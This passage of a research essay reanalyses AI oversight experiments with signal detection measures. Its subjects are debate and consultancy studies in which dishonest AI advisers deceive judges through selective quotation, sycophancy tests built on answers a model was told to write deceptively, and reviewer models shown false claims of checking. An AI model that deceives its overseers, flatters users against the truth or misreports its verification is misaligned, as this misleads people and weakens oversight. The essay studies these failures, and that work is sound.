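Research on debate between AI systems offers another way to measure both rates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave people questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. In the comparison condition, called "consultancy", one adviser who had read the story was randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The judge could ask questions and see short verified quotations from the story before choosing between the two answers.

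H is the share of honest advisers whom judges believed, and F is the same share for dishonest advisers. Michael and colleagues ran 96 consultancies with human advisers and 76 with GPT-4. The 19 participants, who served as both judges and human advisers, were mostly members of a university debating team and researchers on the project.

Dishonest human advisers deceived the judges 40% of the time. Overall accuracy with human advisers was 74%, so if half of them were honest, judges were right about 88% of the time with honest advisers (H). H would be 91% if 45% of the advisers were honest, and 85% if 55% were. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges were right 74% of the time when it was honest and 87% when it was dishonest.

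Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger version with GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser. Twenty-one judges made 953 judgements, about 470 of them consultancies, and got 22% of the consultancies wrong. The researchers read every failed case and labelled its causes. In 74% of the failures, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 13%, an adviser defending the right answer chose poor quotations. So between 74% and 87% of the failures involved a dishonest adviser. Since honest and dishonest advisers were equally common, F was between 33% and 38% and H between 89% and 94%.

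| Adviser | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Michael and colleagues | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4, Michael and colleagues | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 89–94% | 33–38% | 1.7–1.9 | −0.4 to −0.6 |

The judges' overall accuracy looks similar with human advisers (74%) and GPT-4 (80%), but the judges believed the human advisers far more often, whether or not they were honest. The difference in c is 0.70, about three standard errors, while the difference in d′ is less than one standard error. Michael and colleagues say the judges did better with GPT-4 at least partly because it was a poor liar. That explains the low F, but GPT-4 was also less convincing when it told the truth, so the clearest difference is in overall persuasiveness.

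Judges may have had a different standard for each kind of adviser. In feedback sessions, participants discussed tactics for dealing with the AI, such as asking it about the other answer, because it often gave itself away. Most of the advice on human advisers was to press them for more evidence. Judges' experience may also differ between the two rows, because the researchers introduced AI advisers late in the project, when the group of participants had changed.

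Half of the advisers were dishonest, so the best criterion was zero, and judges were too lenient with both human advisers and GPT-4-Turbo. When a consultancy failed, the adviser had usually quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and left out the ones that refuted it. The judge couldn't tell an adviser who was hiding contrary evidence from an honest one who had none. Khan and colleagues found that judges had followed a dishonest adviser who lacked plausible evidence in only 14% of failed consultancies, so the leniency wasn't mainly due to gullibility.

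The failure rates with dishonest advisers don't measure how often ordinary AI mistakes mislead judges. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because the adviser sets out to defend a wrong answer half the time. A model that is simply mistaken has no reason to leave out evidence against its answer.

### More persuasive advisers

Khan and colleagues also tested more persuasive advisers, this time with language models as judges. They had the adviser write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. This imitates the pressure of training on approval without changing the adviser. As the number of versions grew, advisers persuaded the judge more often, but dishonest advisers gained more than honest ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

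When H is already high, it has little room to rise, so a leniency shift will raise F more than H even if discrimination is unchanged. For example, with d′ at 1.5, moving c from −0.5 to −1 raises H from 89% to 96% and F from 40% to 60%. Accuracy falls from 75% to 68%, although the judge separates honest from dishonest advisers as well as before. The direction of the changes therefore can't show whether judges lost discrimination or became more lenient.

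Evidence from human judges also points to a shift in the criterion, c. Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two models that had done worse at persuading AI judges. People's accuracy differed less between honest and dishonest advisers than it had with GPT-4-Turbo. This smaller gap means c was closer to zero, so people were less inclined to side with the weaker advisers, whether or not they were honest.

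### What an opposing debater adds

In a debate, two advisers defend opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of human debates, compared with 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

A debate has no H or F of the kind calculated above, because the judge chooses between two debaters rather than accepting or rejecting a single adviser. One of the debaters is always right, so a tendency to believe advisers favours neither side. Debate might therefore help simply because it removes the effect of leniency. To test this, we can calculate how accurate a consultancy judge would be with the same d′ but the best possible criterion. When half of the advisers are honest, that accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

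A debate also gives the judge a second argument to compare with the first. If the two arguments are as easy to judge as those in consultancies, and the judge's impressions of them vary independently, a judge who picks the more convincing one will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2). This formula for paired comparisons assumes that the debaters' attacks on each other give the judge no further information.

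| Advisers or debaters | One adviser, best criterion | Expected from comparing two arguments | Observed in debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Michael and colleagues | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4, Michael and colleagues | 81% | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 80–83% | 88–91% | 88% |

When the debaters were humans or GPT-4-Turbo, judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so removing leniency isn't enough to explain the results. But the improvement is about what we would expect from seeing a case for each side, even if neither debater had answered the other.

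Rebuttals may still help judges. Both experiments gave a single adviser about twice as much text per round as each debater, and the human debates were also shorter overall. This may have made each side's argument harder to judge, and the rebuttals may have offset that. The expected figure for human debates is also imprecise, since a change of one standard error in d′ would move it to 79% or 89%.

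A fairer test would show judges two separate arguments for opposite answers, written with no chance to reply, and compare this with a debate of the same length. One result from Khan and colleagues comes close. Language models judging debates were most accurate after one or two rounds, and in the first round the debaters write simultaneously, so they can't respond to each other. People may get more from later rounds. Michael and colleagues found that judges had stopped after one round in 25% of the human debates they got wrong. We can't tell whether stopping early caused those mistakes without also knowing how often judges stopped after one round and were right.

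The GPT-4 debates don't fit the pattern. Judges were 78% accurate, well below the 89% expected from comparing two arguments and no better than with a single GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 often reused quotations in these debates, and judges gave it low marks for engaging with its opponent. In consultancies, judges could also concentrate their questions on one adviser until its replies revealed that it was defending the wrong answer. A second argument may add little when the debaters are weak and questioning is the judge's best source of information.

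### Errors in the answer key

These calculations treat the answer key as correct. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was right. From the replies, the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would agree with the key about 92.5% of the time.

Errors in the answer key make some honest advisers look dishonest and some dishonest ones look honest. If 7.5% of the official answers are wrong and the judges' choices follow the truth, the measured rates of 88% and 40% for human advisers correspond to true rates of about 92% and 36%. That would raise d′ from 1.43 to 1.78 but move c only from −0.46 to −0.53. The same correction raises accuracy in human debates from 84% to 90%, which again matches the prediction for judges comparing two arguments. So these errors don't change the comparison between debate and consultancy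 much.

### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in both debate experiments knew nothing about the stories, so they had no earlier beliefs for an adviser to exploit. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers a harder case, claims about COVID-19, where some judges accepted the scientific consensus and others were sceptical of it. Quality filtering left 448 consultancies and 448 debates. Both groups judged more accurately after debates, and judges with mainstream views benefited more.

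Among judges with mainstream views who started with a wrong answer and kept it, confidence rose more after consultancy (20.0%) than after debate (9.9%). Among sceptical judges, debate raised confidence substantially only in those who started with the right answer and kept it.

H and F can't be calculated from accuracy and confidence, though. Even if they could, a single pair of rates might mislead when judges have strong views, because a judge may believe every adviser who agrees with them and doubt every one who doesn't. If the data were pooled over claims, that judge could have a c near zero and seem neutral towards advisers. H and F would have to be calculated separately for advisers who supported the judge's earlier belief and for those who opposed it.

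## Preference tests between agreeable and truthful answers

Researchers call an AI assistant sycophantic if it agrees with users' stated beliefs even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided the founding evidence that human feedback encourages sycophancy. In its main test, raters usually, but not reliably, preferred a truthful correction to a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. Every user in that test was wrong, however, so we can't tell whether raters who chose the agreeable answer believed it or just liked that it agreed.

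### The misconception test

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers, and about 50 from a podcast that debunks health fads. The researchers generated the rest with GPT-4, and one of them checked the results. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes "sound can travel through a vacuum", and the hardest includes "the sun is yellow when viewed from space".

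In each case, the user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer agrees and defends the claim in a paragraph, and the other explains why it is wrong. Crowdworkers saw the user's message with both answers and said which was better, without looking anything up. Five people judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in all. The researchers also compared the scores that Claude 2's preference model gave to the answers. (A preference model is a reward model under another name. This one had learned from both human and AI judgements.)

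| Who chose | Alternative to the agreeable answer | Misconceptions | Chose the agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | One-line correction | All | 95% |
| Preference model | Explained correction | Hardest level | 45% |
| Average crowdworker | Explained correction | Hardest level | Over 35% |

The 95% figure isn't good evidence of a preference for agreement. The corrections were single sentences such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", and a scorer that rewards detail would rate almost any full paragraph higher. Comparing the corrections with one-line agreements would have been fairer.

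The agreeable answers were also unusually persuasive. The researchers told the model that wrote them to "deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements" and to keep the deception subtle. They then sampled 4,096 versions and used a preference model to pick the best. The same model wrote the explained corrections when simply asked to refute the belief, and the paper doesn't describe a similar selection for them. The results therefore show how well people resist deliberate deception, as with the dishonest advisers in the debate experiments, and ordinary mistakes might fool them less often.

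The hardest level contains 33 statements, or 165 human comparisons, so the standard error of a 35% share is about 4 points, or more if a few very persuasive answers fooled everyone who saw them. Sharma and colleagues warn that some of the misconceptions may be true. Any true ones probably ended up in the hardest level, because the levels depend on how plausible Claude 2 found each statement. For example, "Vegan diets can prevent chronic disease" is at least arguable. If a tenth of the statements at that level were true, and 80% of people rightly chose the agreeing answer for those, the share for the real misconceptions would be 30% instead of 35%.

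### No threshold, but a pull toward agreement

This test has no hit rate (H) or false-alarm rate (F) because raters chose between two answers. The people who judged outputs before and after RLHF instead approved or rejected each one separately. Here, even a rater with very low standards had to pick one of the two answers, so there is no approval threshold that could be lenient.

A preference model gives each answer its own score, but these scores don't provide a threshold either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that comparisons determine the scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. A score of 2 might therefore go to a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another.

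Choices between two answers can have a different bias, though. Raters may favour an answer because it agrees with the user, whatever the truth, perhaps because it seems kinder. The share who choose the truthful answer combines this pull with their ability to tell truth from error. The misconception test fills only one row of the table needed to separate them (the percentages are for crowdworkers at the hardest level):

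| | Answer agrees with the user | Answer disagrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | False answer: about 35% | True answer: about 65% |
| User is right | True answer: not tested | False answer: not tested |

Write t for how strongly raters favour the true answer and g for how strongly they favour the agreeing one, both in z units. When the user is wrong, the two work against each other. When the user is right, they work together:

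Share choosing the truth when the user is wrong = Φ(t − g)

Share choosing the truth when the user is right = Φ(t + g)

So t is half the sum of the two shares' z scores, and g is half their difference. Under the equal-variance model, t equals d′/√2. The pull g is a bias, like c, but in which answer raters choose rather than in how much quality they demand.

Suppose two groups of raters each choose the truthful answer 50% of the time when the user is wrong. One group can't tell truth from error. The other has a d′ of 1.05, which would let it pick the truthful answer 77% of the time if nothing else influenced the choice, but it also prefers answers that agree with the user.

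| Raters | Chose the truth, user wrong | Chose the truth, user right | d′ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell truth from error | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Can tell, but drawn to agreement | 50% | 93% | 1.05 | 0.74 |

In a study of mistaken users, raters who can't tell truth from error and raters who can but are drawn to agreement could both choose the truthful answer 50% of the time. The first group needs evidence, such as sources they can open. The second might do better if the researchers hid the user's opinion or asked only which answer was more accurate. The difference also matters for training, because a reward model can learn to reward both truth and agreement from the second group but can't learn anything about either from the first, who are guessing.

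The crowdworkers' result at the hardest level, where they chose the truth 65% of the time, is just as ambiguous. If they had no pull toward agreement, their d′ was 0.54, and they would also choose the truth 65% of the time when the user was right. If their d′ was 1.05, they had a pull of 0.36 and would choose the truth 86% of the time when the user was right. With a d′ of 2, they would do so 99% of the time. Another 165 comparisons in which the user was right would probably be enough to tell 65% from 86%.

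Sharma and colleagues tried to remove the preference model's bias towards agreeing with users. Before it scored the answers, they added a request to assess only the accuracy of the user's statement and ignore what the user believed. They then used the preference model to pick the best of up to 4,096 answers from another model told to deceive, some of which were truthful anyway. With the request, it picked truthful answers more often. This suggests that it had been favouring agreement even when it could detect the truthful answer. But the users were still all wrong, so the request might simply have made it favour disagreement.

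### What the preference labels add

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 choices that people had made between ordinary answers. The choices came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train assistants. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, which was more polite, which better matched the user's beliefs, and so on for 23 features. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

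P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. The weight of that feature is α, and σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was preferred, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some checks. The result for tone fits the effect of assertive wording on crowdworkers. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

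The regression can estimate the preference for the more agreeable of two equally truthful answers, which the misconception test cannot, because it gives truthfulness and agreement separate weights. This preference looks small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 points, so agreement raised it from 50% to at most about 56%, which corresponds to a g of 0.15. If the crowdworkers in the misconception test had the same preference, removing it would have raised their share of truthful choices at the hardest level from 65% to only 70%. Most of their wrong choices would then have come from failing to recognise the truth.

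That estimate could be too low or too high. Mistakes in GPT-4's labels would tend to make the effect of agreement look smaller than it is. But the agreement feature covers the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, so it also counts responses that aren't sycophantic, such as giving vegetarian recipes to a user who asked for them. The regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, and nobody had labelled which users were right.

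### Splitting the labels by whether the user was right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) added those labels in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They took human choices from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated how far each answer agreed with it on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

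Their main measure is a margin: the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. Overall, the margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. These are some of the results by type of claim:

| Dataset | Factual, valid | Factual, contested | Moral or interpersonal, contested | Moral or interpersonal, invalid |
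|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +14.5 | +9.8 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +14.2 | +7.8 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +4.1 | +1.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

If raters cared only about agreement, the margin would not depend on whether a claim was valid. If they cared only about truth, it would be positive for valid claims, negative for invalid ones, and close to zero for contested claims, which have substantial evidence on both sides.

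The HH-RLHF results suggest that both validity and agreement influenced raters. The margin in favour of agreement falls as the user's claims become less valid, so raters could tell valid claims from invalid ones to some extent. But the margin is nearly 10 points for contested factual claims, where truth gives little reason to side with the user, and it stays slightly positive for invalid moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators show some discrimination and hardly any preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the margin falls for factual claims but not for moral ones, where voters favoured agreement at least as much when the user was wrong.

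Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter, partly because the margin is often largest where agreement is appropriate. The small overall margins support this conclusion, but a large margin for valid claims doesn't show that raters reward only deserved agreement. Raters who can tell truth from error but also favor agreement would produce the same pattern, because the two influences add up when the user is right and partly cancel when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a model may learn to agree in general if most users in a dataset are right.

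Some of these differences may be due to chance. A published cell can contain as few as about 100 pairs, which would give its margin a standard error of 7 or 8 points. The grader's yes-or-no verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of human labellers in 92% of 299 test cases, but that doesn't show that every claim labelled contested or invalid was labelled correctly. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable answer may win because a better model wrote it.

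Other recent studies measure the appeal of agreement where there is no clear truth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose the other assistants to say their choice understood them best, but no more or less likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four assistants, either to discuss topics such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails. People found an assistant told to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than an ordinary one, but rated openly sycophantic assistants no higher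 than the ordinary one. Neither study can show how people trade off agreement against truth, because neither separated users who were right from those who were wrong.

### How training can amplify a minority preference

Raters in the misconception test mostly chose the truth, so it may seem that training on their choices would make a model less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues show why it might not on every question. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all agreeing answers to a question have one reward and all corrections another, the odds of agreeing become:

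New odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction. The gap is therefore positive on any question where more than half of raters choose the agreeing answer. The average over all questions may not show which questions these are.

Suppose that 70% of raters choose the agreeing answer for 10 of the 33 hardest misconceptions, and 20% do for the other 23. The average is 35%, close to the human result. If a model agrees with users half the time before training, then with β = 3 it will agree 93% of the time on the 10 misconceptions and 2% of the time on the other 23. Its overall rate of agreement falls from 50% to 29%, but it now almost always endorses the errors that fool most raters. (The effect also depends on where the model starts. One that never endorses an error has nothing for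 training to amplify.)

To find out how common such questions are, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken view, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

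Raters might favour agreement because they want to support the user, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's misconception. A rater who shares the misconception is failing to tell truth from error, so only the wish to be supportive belongs in g. Testing the same fact with a user who is right and a user who is wrong would distinguish the two explanations. If a user correctly says that the sun looks white from space, a supportive rater will agree and choose the true answer. A rater who believes the sun looks yellow will choose the false answer whichever colour the user names.

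Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions do the most harm when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. In Sharma and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated answers to messages someone else had written, which should have weakened this effect, though many crowdworkers may have held the same common misconceptions.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so a developer would have to know when that is. Penalizing all agreement would reduce the tendency toward sycophancy but would also teach the model to contradict users who are right.

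### A fuller design, used on models

Tests of language models are more likely than tests of raters to include users who are right. In Sharma and colleagues' own tests of models, some simulated users suggested the correct answer and others an incorrect one. SycEval, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, reports changes from wrong to right ("progressive") separately from changes from right to wrong ("regressive"). *FIGS* (2026) explains that in SycEval a model answers a question, a challenger disputes the answer, and a grader checks whether the model has moved in either direction. The challenges range from a plain contradiction to one that includes a made-up citation.

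*PARROT* (2025) reports that SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, with most changes toward the truth. This could happen even if the models couldn't tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong at first and corrects 42 of them when challenged, but also abandons 28 of its 40 right answers. Most of its changes are improvements, yet it changes its answer 70% of the time whether it was right or wrong. Measuring discrimination therefore requires comparing the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects with the share of initially right answers that it abandons.

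In an audit of the SycEval benchmark, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that how often models gave in depended on where the prompt placed the instruction about answer format.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used SycEval and two other benchmarks to track sycophancy in three families of open models through training. The models were already highly sycophantic before preference training, which raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't show what raters prefer.

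The headline figures for SycEval count only changes from right to wrong answers. In the Tülu 3 family, this rate fell from 50.9% to 45.1% during preference training. The model may have become better at recognising bad objections, or it may have become less likely to change its answer after any objection, good or bad. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such rates depend on both how far a user's claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its original answer, and that the later stages of training mostly change the latter.

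## AI reviewers shown accounts of checking

Companies increasingly use one language model to review another's work, which often comes with the first model's account of how it checked that work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a thorough-sounding account made some reviewing models reject more correct work, although the usual worry is that it will make them miss mistakes. They concluded that detailed accounts shift a reviewer's criterion but not its sensitivity. They report both error rates, so we can test this conclusion on their data.

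### Four accounts of one recommendation

Chen and colleagues built 19 tasks from real Yelp reviews of restaurants in three American cities. In each task, a user lists several criteria and an assistant recommends a restaurant that either meets them all or fails exactly one. In their example, the user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville for budget, food and service. The correct recommendation is Le Sel, in the second of four price tiers, and the wrong one is Chateau West, in the third.

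The reviewing model saw the request, four candidate restaurants, some review excerpts and the recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. Chen and colleagues varied the account of the checking, which they call a procedural trace:

1. No account.
2. A four-step summary.
3. A seven-step walkthrough that declares each criterion satisfied.
4. The same walkthrough plus a claim that the assistant re-examined one criterion and confirmed it. If the recommendation is wrong, this is the criterion that the restaurant breaks, so the claim is false.

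They also varied whether each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Without labels, a reviewer could read a complaint about an $80 meal but couldn't tell which restaurant had served it. Everything else within a task stayed the same, so any change in the verdicts had to come from the account, the labels or randomness in the models' answers.

The reviewers were two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.6 and 4.7) and three open-weight models: Qwen3-Next-80B, Gemma 3 27B and MiniMax M2.5. The instructions told them that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims against the evidence. Each model judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable verdicts, about half of them on wrong recommendations.

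### More rejections of correct work

Chen and colleagues count a rejected error as a hit and a rejected correct recommendation as a false alarm. If we count approvals instead, H is 100% minus their false-alarm rate, F is 100% minus their hit rate, and the sign of c reverses.

The models rejected 99.3% of errors when they saw no account and 100% when they saw either of the two longest accounts, so F fell from 0.7% to zero. In 98% of these rejections, they also named the criterion that the restaurant failed to meet. The accounts did not make the models more likely to accept errors, at least when the errors were this easy to see.

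But the models also approved fewer correct recommendations. With unlabelled reviews, Qwen's H, the share of correct recommendations it approved, fell from 42% when it saw no account to 4% when it saw the longest. MiniMax's H fell from 47% to 25%. H also fell for the two Opus models, from 78% to 70% and from 74% to 63%, but neither trend was significant. Across all five models, each step up in the account's detail multiplied the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by 1.44.

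Most of the increase came between the summary and the walkthrough. Chen and colleagues take the plateau after that as evidence that length alone doesn't explain the effect. This evidence is weak because the longest account has only one more step than the walkthrough.

### Does only the criterion move?

Chen and colleagues report d′ only for the five models pooled, and c for Qwen and Gemma in six conditions. Each combination of model, account and labelling has 57 verdicts on correct recommendations and 57 on wrong ones, so we can recover the counts from the published percentages. These counts reproduce all six values of c and let us calculate the missing values of d′.

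| Model and reviews | Account | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unlabelled | None | 42% | 0% | 2.19 | 1.29 |
| Qwen, unlabelled | Longest | 4% | 0% | 0.67 | 2.05 |
| Qwen, labelled | None | 75% | 0% | 3.06 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, labelled | Longest | 35% | 0% | 2.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemma, unlabelled | None | 63% | 5% | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Gemma, unlabelled | Longest | 42% | 0% | 2.19 | 1.29 |
| Gemma, labelled | None | 95% | 0% | 3.93 | 0.41 |
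| Gemma, labelled | Longest | 70% | 0% | 2.90 | 0.93 |

For Qwen with unlabelled reviews, d′ calculated from Chen and colleagues' own counts falls from 2.19 to 0.67, although they write that d′ "does not collapse" as the criterion moves.

The fall is partly a product of the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues use the log-linear correction, which turns zero approvals out of 57 into an F of 0.9%. Then z(F) is −2.38 whenever a model catches every error, however easily it does so. Only H can change the results, and it changes both of them:

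d′ = z(H) + 2.38

c = ½[2.38 − z(H)]

So when H falls, d′ must fall by twice as much as c rises. For Qwen, c rises by 0.76 and d′ falls by 1.52. Hautus (1995) simulated this correction in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* and found that it always underestimated d′. The bias grew as the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction. A reviewer that only became stricter could therefore appear to have lost discrimination.

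At least three explanations fit Qwen's published rates:

| What changed | True F | True d′ | True c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the criterion | 0.01% → almost 0 | 3.5 → 3.5 | 1.9 → 3.5 |
| Both | 0.9% → 0.9% | 2.2 → 0.7 | 1.3 → 2.0 |
| Only discrimination | 0.05% → 4% | 3.1 → 0 | 1.7 → 1.7 |

The last row is the least likely, because a reviewer that approves 4% of errors would catch all 57 only about 10% of the time. But the 57 verdicts come from three runs on each of 19 tasks, and models often give the same verdict each time (Opus 4.7 changed its verdict between runs in only 1% of cases). If the three runs on a task count as one, the chance is 46%.

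"Criterion only" is therefore possible for Qwen, but the rates don't establish it, so the verdict is "not separable". The models' reasons offer some support for "criterion only". The broken criterion appeared in their reasons about equally often whichever account they were shown, so the errors evidently still looked like errors. Discrimination could still have fallen, because d′ would also drop if the accounts made only the correct recommendations look worse.

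Gemma's results show how much d′ can depend on a few verdicts. With unlabelled reviews, Gemma missed three errors when given no account and none when given the longest, and its d′ rose by 0.3. This fits a pure criterion shift well, because if d′ had stayed at 1.88, we would expect Gemma to miss about one error in 57 with the longest account. With labelled reviews, it missed no errors in either condition, and its computed d′ was 1.0 lower with the longest account than with none.

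The pooled figures have the same weakness. With unlabelled reviews, pooled d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68 and c from 0.94 to 1.58, and Chen and colleagues attribute the whole drop in accuracy (from 80% to 70%) to the criterion. But d′ rose only because the models missed four of 285 errors when they saw no account and none when they saw the longest. If they had caught those four, pooled d′ would have fallen from 3.19 to 2.68. The average of the models' individual d′ values also fell, from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

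The paper's practical advice also depends on those four misses. Chen and colleagues estimate that a detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Three of the four misses were Gemma's, so the estimate could easily be very different in another sample.

F was close to zero because the errors were easy to catch, with the evidence against a wrong recommendation always on screen. In the Nashville example, the list of candidates gives each restaurant's price tier, so a reviewer could spot the error without reading any reviews. With harder errors, F could vary more. Using them would also test whether a false claim of checking can hide a less obvious mistake, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine.

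The models' confidence ratings, given on a scale from 0 to 100, might still show whether they could tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The paper compares these ratings only for correct recommendations, where Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 when it wrongly rejected them and 94.9 when it rightly accepted them. It would be more useful to compare Qwen's confidence when it rejected wrong recommendations with its confidence when it rejected correct ones. If it was more confident when rejecting the wrong ones, it could still tell the two apart to some extent, even while rejecting nearly everything.

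### Labels as missing information

Labelling the reviews reduced wrongful rejections. With the longest account, H rose from 4% to 35% for Qwen, from 42% to 70% for Gemma and from 25% to 46% for MiniMax. Chen and colleagues say this removed part of the criterion shift.

However, labels also give reviewers information that should improve discrimination. Reviewers were instructed to verify, and they can't confirm that the recommended restaurant has good food and service without knowing which restaurant a comment describes. When F is zero, better discrimination raises H and so lowers the computed c, which looks like leniency. Some of the rejections without labels may even have been reasonable, like the contractors' rejections of unintelligible maths solutions that ended in the right number.

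Chen and colleagues had two language models classify the reasons for all 934 wrongful rejections, and checked a sample against human judgements. Without labels, the reason in about 60% of cases was that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With labels, that reason disappeared, but wrongful rejections fell by only 42%, from 592 to 342. Rejections because no review confirmed a criterion rose from about 65 to about 165. Some reviewers seem to have raised a new objection once the labels removed the first, as we would expect if they had a strict standard.

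Longer accounts still lowered H in the three open-weight models when the reviews had labels. This is better evidence of a criterion shift than the results without labels, because the reviewers had the information they needed to check the recommendation. The account argued for whichever restaurant the assistant had picked, so a reviewer could have ignored it without losing any useful information. But F was still at or near zero, so correct recommendations alone may have come to look worse.

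### Unequal variances in language models

Even with enough missed errors to measure F properly, d′ from a single pair of rates would depend on the equal-variance assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Cacioli used the average log-probability a model gave to the words of its own answer as the measure of evidence strength, and divided that scale into 20 bins to plot ROC curves.

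Such a curve, plotted in z units, has a slope of 1 if the variances are equal. All 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature gave a slope below 1, with a reported range of 0.52 to 0.84. The standard deviation of the evidence was therefore 1.2 to 1.9 times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones.

With slopes like these, each one-unit rise in a reviewer's threshold would add 0.16 to 0.48 to the computed d′. If Qwen's impressions of the restaurants had spreads that gave such slopes, a pure criterion shift that took H from 42% to 4% would raise d′ by 0.3 to 1.4 in a very large sample. With 57 verdicts of each kind, the computed d′ would instead fall by 1.5 because of the ceiling on error detection.

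We don't know whether Qwen's spreads were like this, because Cacioli measured the probability models assigned to their own answers, and Qwen was judging someone else's recommendation. Cacioli's results also depended heavily on which wrong answers were used. When the wording of both correct and wrong answers was fixed, correct answers were slightly less probable than the models' own mistakes in most conditions, but much more probable than wrong answers picked at random.

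Unequal variance also occurs in people, and not only in memory tests. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) analysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they could see a target. Their impressions varied about 1.5 times as much when the target was present as when it was absent, equivalent to a slope of about 0.66 (against 0.80 in memory tests). On average, d′ was 29% higher than da based on confidence ratings. The ratio differs so much between tasks that an analyst with only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate can't safely use a ratio from another study.

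Miyoshi and colleagues suggest using response times when there are no confidence ratings. They treat faster answers as more certain, which gives several points on the ROC curve, and the resulting da closely matched the da calculated from confidence ratings. The method has been tested only on quick visual judgements, so it may not work for people who spend ten minutes checking a program.

### Do bias manipulations move only bias?

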